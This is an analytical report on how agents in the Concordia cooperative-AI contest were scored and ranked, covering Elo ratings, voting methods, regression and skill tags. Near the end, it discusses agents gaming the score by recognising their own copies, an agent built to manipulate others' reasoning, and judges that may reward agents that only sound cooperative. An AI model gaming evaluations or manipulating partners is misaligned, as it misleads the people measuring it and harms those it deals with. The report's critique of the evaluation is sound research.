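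Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the test. Smith and colleagues suggest overfitting, meaning that the agents fit the practice scenarios too closely. The uncooperative partners may also have lowered the scores, because strikes and alliances are harder to organize when others refuse to join. Comparing the agents' development scores with their results against only the cooperative test populations would help separate the two explanations.

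## How agents were scored and ranked, and how far the scores can be trusted

The development phase had a leaderboard, but it did not count. After that phase, the organisers ran each team's final agent in 14 held-out scenarios and ranked the agents by Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins and losses. The leading agents then entered a cross-play round, in which agents from different teams played with each other, and this round decided the winners. The organisers had offered $10,000 in prizes to the top performers.

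The two published timetables for 2024 disagree:

| Step | Cooperative AI Foundation, contest page | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Development begins | 18 September | 15 September |
| Development ends | 31 October | 15 November |
| Final agents due | No separate date | 19 November |
| Evaluation begins | 1 November | Straight after development |
| Finalists hear the result | 20 November | No date |
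| Entry details due | 3 December | No date |
| Winners announced | NeurIPS, 9–15 December | NeurIPS, December |

The organisers probably extended development by two weeks, which would explain why the dates Smith and colleagues gave afterwards differ from those the foundation published in advance. They probably also moved the date for telling finalists, because otherwise they would have had only one day to run 25 agents through 14 scenarios.

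Smith and colleagues are also inconsistent about the size of the final, writing in some places that the top five agents advanced and in others that the top six did. Their results list five entries and the *rational agent*, the baseline they compared submissions against. That agent came 16th in the first stage, so the organisers must have added it for comparison.

### What the score measured

Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. In their formal protocol, it depends on the proportion of players who adopt cooperative strategies together. In their account of the contest, a reward model built on a language model scored each agent based on its individual return. The Cooperative AI Foundation had promised to rank agents by average returns, which fits the second description.

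The two measures can favour opposite choices. In the earlier one-day strike, a worker whose three colleagues will strike regardless of what she does earns more by staying at work. A score based on her return therefore favours working, but a score based on the proportion of cooperators favours striking, because joining her colleagues raises that proportion from 75% to 100%.

Both measures should reward the same behaviour in a cooperation-eliciting scenario, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test scenarios were not cooperation-eliciting.

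The contest probably used individual returns, because Smith and colleagues call the protocol an ideal that practical limits kept them from fully meeting. They do not list the reward model's criteria for each substrate, so readers have to look for them in the released code. They also do not report comparing the reward model's scores with human judgements of the same games. An error by the reward model could affect every later step, from the average scores to the final ranking.

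### An average of 0.426

For their statistical analysis, Smith and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (*s* − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − *s*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *s* is the agent's raw score, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario. If one worker's earnings in the strike can range from 8 to 18 coins, 16 coins becomes 0.8 and 10 becomes 0.2. Some raw scores were minus infinity. Smith and colleagues replaced these with the theoretical minimum but do not explain what produced them.

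The average agent scored 0.426. Agents averaged more than half the maximum in several scenarios and nearly 90% in one. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is considerable room for progress, but how much depends on what the maximum represents. In the strike, full cooperation earns 0.8, because only a free-rider can earn the maximum of 18 coins. In the earlier haggling example, two merchants divide 3 coins of gains. If the maximum is all 3 coins for one merchant, an even split gives each of them 0.5, and no deal can raise their average above that. An average of 0.426 would then be close to the best the pair could do. If the contest's maximums worked like this, the gap between 0.426 and 1 overstates how much better the agents could have cooperated.

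The standard error of this average is only 0.005, probably because there were so many games. But many games in the same 14 scenarios give little information about how agents would score in a fifteenth. If average scores typically differed by 0.2 from one scenario to another, the standard error for scenarios of this general kind would be about 0.2/√14, or 0.05, ten times larger. Smith and colleagues accept that the 14 scenarios cover only a small part of the situations agents may meet, and that all of them rely on text. The earlier Melting Pot contest used 51 held-out scenarios.

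### From scores to Elo ratings

The organisers randomised the settings within each substrate, and Smith and colleagues say this made raw scores incomparable between agents and between scenarios. For example, a seller can gain up to 3 coins from a buyer who will pay 5 for an apple if the apple cost 2, but only 1 coin if it cost 4. A simple average would also give most weight to the scenarios with the largest scores.

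Elo avoids the problem of scale by using only wins and losses. Smith and colleagues do not say exactly what counted as a win, but entries in the first stage mostly played with the organisers' background players, so a win presumably meant scoring higher than another entry in the same scenario. If the two entries had different random settings, one could win because its settings were more favourable.

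The ranking library Scorio documents the standard formula for the chance that agent *A* beats agent *B*:

P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A)/400))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are their ratings. The top entry, MegaMind, had a rating of 1588, and the rational agent had 1477. The gap of 111 points gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−111/400)) ≈ 0.65

so MegaMind should win about 65% of the time. After each match, the system adds *K*(*S* − *P*) to an agent's rating, where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the adjustments. With *K* at 32, MegaMind would gain 11 points by beating the rational agent and lose 21 by losing to it. Smith and colleagues state neither their value of *K* nor their scale. Their ratings average 1500, a common starting value, but that is compatible with any scale, so the 65% is correct only if they used the standard one.

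Most of the differences in Elo score were small. Even the 176-point gap between first and last place implies only a 73% chance that the top agent would beat the bottom one. Hyeonggeun Yun's loss-aversion agent took fifth place, the last to qualify for the final, with 1562 points, and larg_best_option_agent missed out with 1558. A four-point lead implies only a 50.6% chance of winning. Smith and colleagues concede that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents are close together.

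Elo also fits mixed-motive situations poorly. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, point out that it is defined only for symmetric two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two finalists haggle over apples and the organisers compare their gains. If they agree on 3.5 coins, each gains 1.5, and if they fail to agree, each gains nothing. Elo would count both results as draws, although only the first involved cooperation. The problem is smaller when the organisers compare entries that played separately with similar partners, because an entry can then win by making a better deal for both sides. Some entrants complained that Elo scores did not match their intuitive idea of cooperation.

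Marris and colleagues also warn that a test with many tasks for the same skill gives that skill extra weight. Fourteen scenarios do not divide evenly among five substrates, so unless the organisers corrected for this, doing well on some substrates counted more than doing well on others.

### Other ways to rank the same results

Smith and colleagues checked the Elo ranking with methods borrowed from elections, treating each scenario as a ballot that ranks the agents from best to worst. *Copeland's method* gives an agent a point for every rival it beats on a majority of ballots and half a point for every tie. *Ranked Pairs* takes these majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. *Iterative Maximal Lotteries* finds the agent, or random mixture of agents, that no rival beats on balance, places it at the top and repeats this with the rest.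 Smith and colleagues also used an experimental method called *Evaluation without Aggregation*, which holds a separate election for each run of a scenario instead of averaging the runs first.

The table shows first-stage ranks among 26 agents in the published order, which assigns different ranks to some agents with equal scores. The last column gives the Elo rank in the final.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without Aggregation | Final |
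|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Yun's loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| larg_best_option_agent | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 | Not in final |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 | Not in final |
| rational_agent | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 |

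MegaMind came first or second by every method, which supports its place at the top of the first stage. The ranking of the contest winner, taehun_cgcal, is much less certain, because it would have missed the final if the organisers had chosen the five finalists by Ranked Pairs or by Evaluation without Aggregation. Smith and colleagues say this agent was never among the top five submissions during evaluation, but their own tables put it in the top five by Elo, Copeland and Maximal Lotteries. They may have meant the development leaderboard.

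None of these methods is the correct one. Marris and colleagues note that voting can resist some distortions, such as those from duplicate strategies, but discards the size of each win. An agent that wins narrowly in eight scenarios and fails badly in six can rank high by voting but low by average score. Whether it is a better cooperator than its rivals depends on how much those failures matter.

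### The final round

In the final, taehun_cgcal came first, Fluffyagent_v16 second and Yun's agent third by all four methods that Smith and colleagues used there. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, wrote taehun_cgcal. The three agents stayed in the same order when the organisers combined the Elo results of both stages.

This agreement shows that the results were consistent, but it does not amount to three separate tests of which agent was best. The Copeland scores were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each agent beat every agent below it. When there are no ties and no cycles (such as *A* beating *B*, *B* beating *C* and *C* beating *A*), the other two voting methods must give the same order. Fluffyagent_v16 was also only 23 Elo points behind the winner, which implies that it would lose about 53% of their matches.

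MegaMind fell from first place to last by Elo, below the rational agent. The voting methods ranked MegaMind fourth and the rational agent last. These rankings can both be right if MegaMind beat the rational agent on most ballots but lost more heavily to the other finalists than the rational agent did.

The change of partners could explain the fall. In the first stage, the agents played mainly with characters the organisers had written, while in the final they played with other strong entries. MegaMind's team had designed it to choose a personality to counter its opponents, which may have worked better on the organisers' simpler characters. Chance could also explain the fall, and it is hard to rule out because Smith and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings. If partners were the cause, the first stage was a poor guide to how agents cooperate with one another, which the contest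 was partly meant to test.

### Did entries beat the baseline?

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported that 15 submissions did better than its highest baseline, the rational agent. This matches the Elo table, where the rational agent is 16th, only three points behind the lowest of the 15, Just_In_Time_JIT_v1. Under the Copeland and Ranked Pairs methods, 13 entries rank above it instead of 15.

Smith and colleagues used a beta regression, a statistical model for scores between 0 and 1, to find out which differences in score were larger than noise. The model adjusted for the difficulty of each scenario and estimated how far each agent was above or below the baseline, the rational agent. Five agents were clearly better than the baseline, but most were either indistinguishable from it or clearly worse.

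The regression is better evidence than rank that an entry improved on the baseline, because a rank doesn't show uncertainty. Chance alone probably wouldn't make five agents look clearly better than the baseline, since with 25 comparisons and 95% intervals, fewer than one would be expected to do so by luck. So some scaffolding did help Gemma 2 9B in these scenarios, but most teams' agents showed no clear gain over one the organisers already had.

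### What the skill tags can show

Smith and colleagues also used the regression approach to test whether scenarios with particular skill tags were harder. Most tags were associated with lower scores. Persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behavior and coordination each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers consider this the expected result if the contest measured the skills it was meant to.

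The result shows that the agents found some kinds of scenario harder than others, and the organisers had chosen the tags before they saw any scores. But it doesn't show that the tagged skills caused the difficulty. Only Reality Show is tagged with convention following, so the tag's effect can't be separated from anything else that made Reality Show hard, such as keeping track of three different games. More generally, five substrates provide only five average levels of difficulty, too few to separate the effects of eight tags. Tags that varied between scenarios of the same substrate would help, but the published descriptions assign tags by substrate.

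A low score can also have causes unrelated to skill. Stubborn partners may leave little to gain, and normalising against a theoretical maximum that no cooperative agent can reach lowers the score. Every substrate had at least two tags, so the contest had no control scenario without social demands.

Smith and colleagues then estimated each agent's abilities with *measurement layouts*, statistical models that infer skills from the kinds of task an agent does well or badly. Persuasion was the main ability separating the top agents from the rational agent, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. The models predicted scores in held-back data better than each agent's average did, although they did worse for some agents, so the tags carry some information. But Smith and colleagues built the ability profiles using only tags associated with lower scores, so the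 profiles are not further evidence that the tags mark difficult skills.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had applied the same technique to the Melting Pot contest. They found that its top entries were more likely to score highly where a scenario required no prosocial skill, and that some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. Four of the five authors also worked on the Concordia paper. Smith and colleagues also plotted the Concordia agents' success without the tagged demands, but they did not discuss whether the leading entries relied on it.

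Their other check was to have a language model read the agents' logs and rate ten traits, including fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated with higher returns. This is only modest support for the claim that cooperative agents scored well, because a language model also assigned the returns, and both models may have given higher scores to agents that merely sounded cooperative. The polite summary of Maeve selling her apples at a loss suggests this can happen.

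### Copies, manipulation and overfitting

An agent that recognises its own copies could earn a high score in resident mode without any ability to cooperate with strangers. The organisers guarded against this with visitor mode, in which the agent has no copies to favour. The two entries known to look for copies, Sherlock and Secret AIgent, both finished below the rational agent by Elo, so the trick did not win the contest, though they may have done badly for other reasons. Measuring the trick's effect would require running the same agents with copy detection switched off. Separate rankings for resident and visitor mode would also help, but Smith and colleagues publish only combined ones.

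The contest gives even less evidence about manipulation. The rankings include no entry called peace_agent, the agent built to manipulate others' reasoning, so readers can't tell whether the scenarios made its approach unprofitable. A score based on individual returns would reward an agent that talked a naive partner into a bad deal. To rule this out, the organisers would also have had to report what the partners earned.

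Smith and colleagues, relying on entrants' reports, say that several agents scored much higher in development than in the test, but they do not publish the two sets of scores side by side. They point out that if overfitting explains the drop, the low test scores may not mark the limit of what language models can do. The drop is also a reason to trust the held-out test more than the leaderboard, because teams had two months of daily feedback to adapt their agents to the public scenarios. However, the mid-contest change of evaluation model and the uncooperative test partners may also have contributed to the drop.
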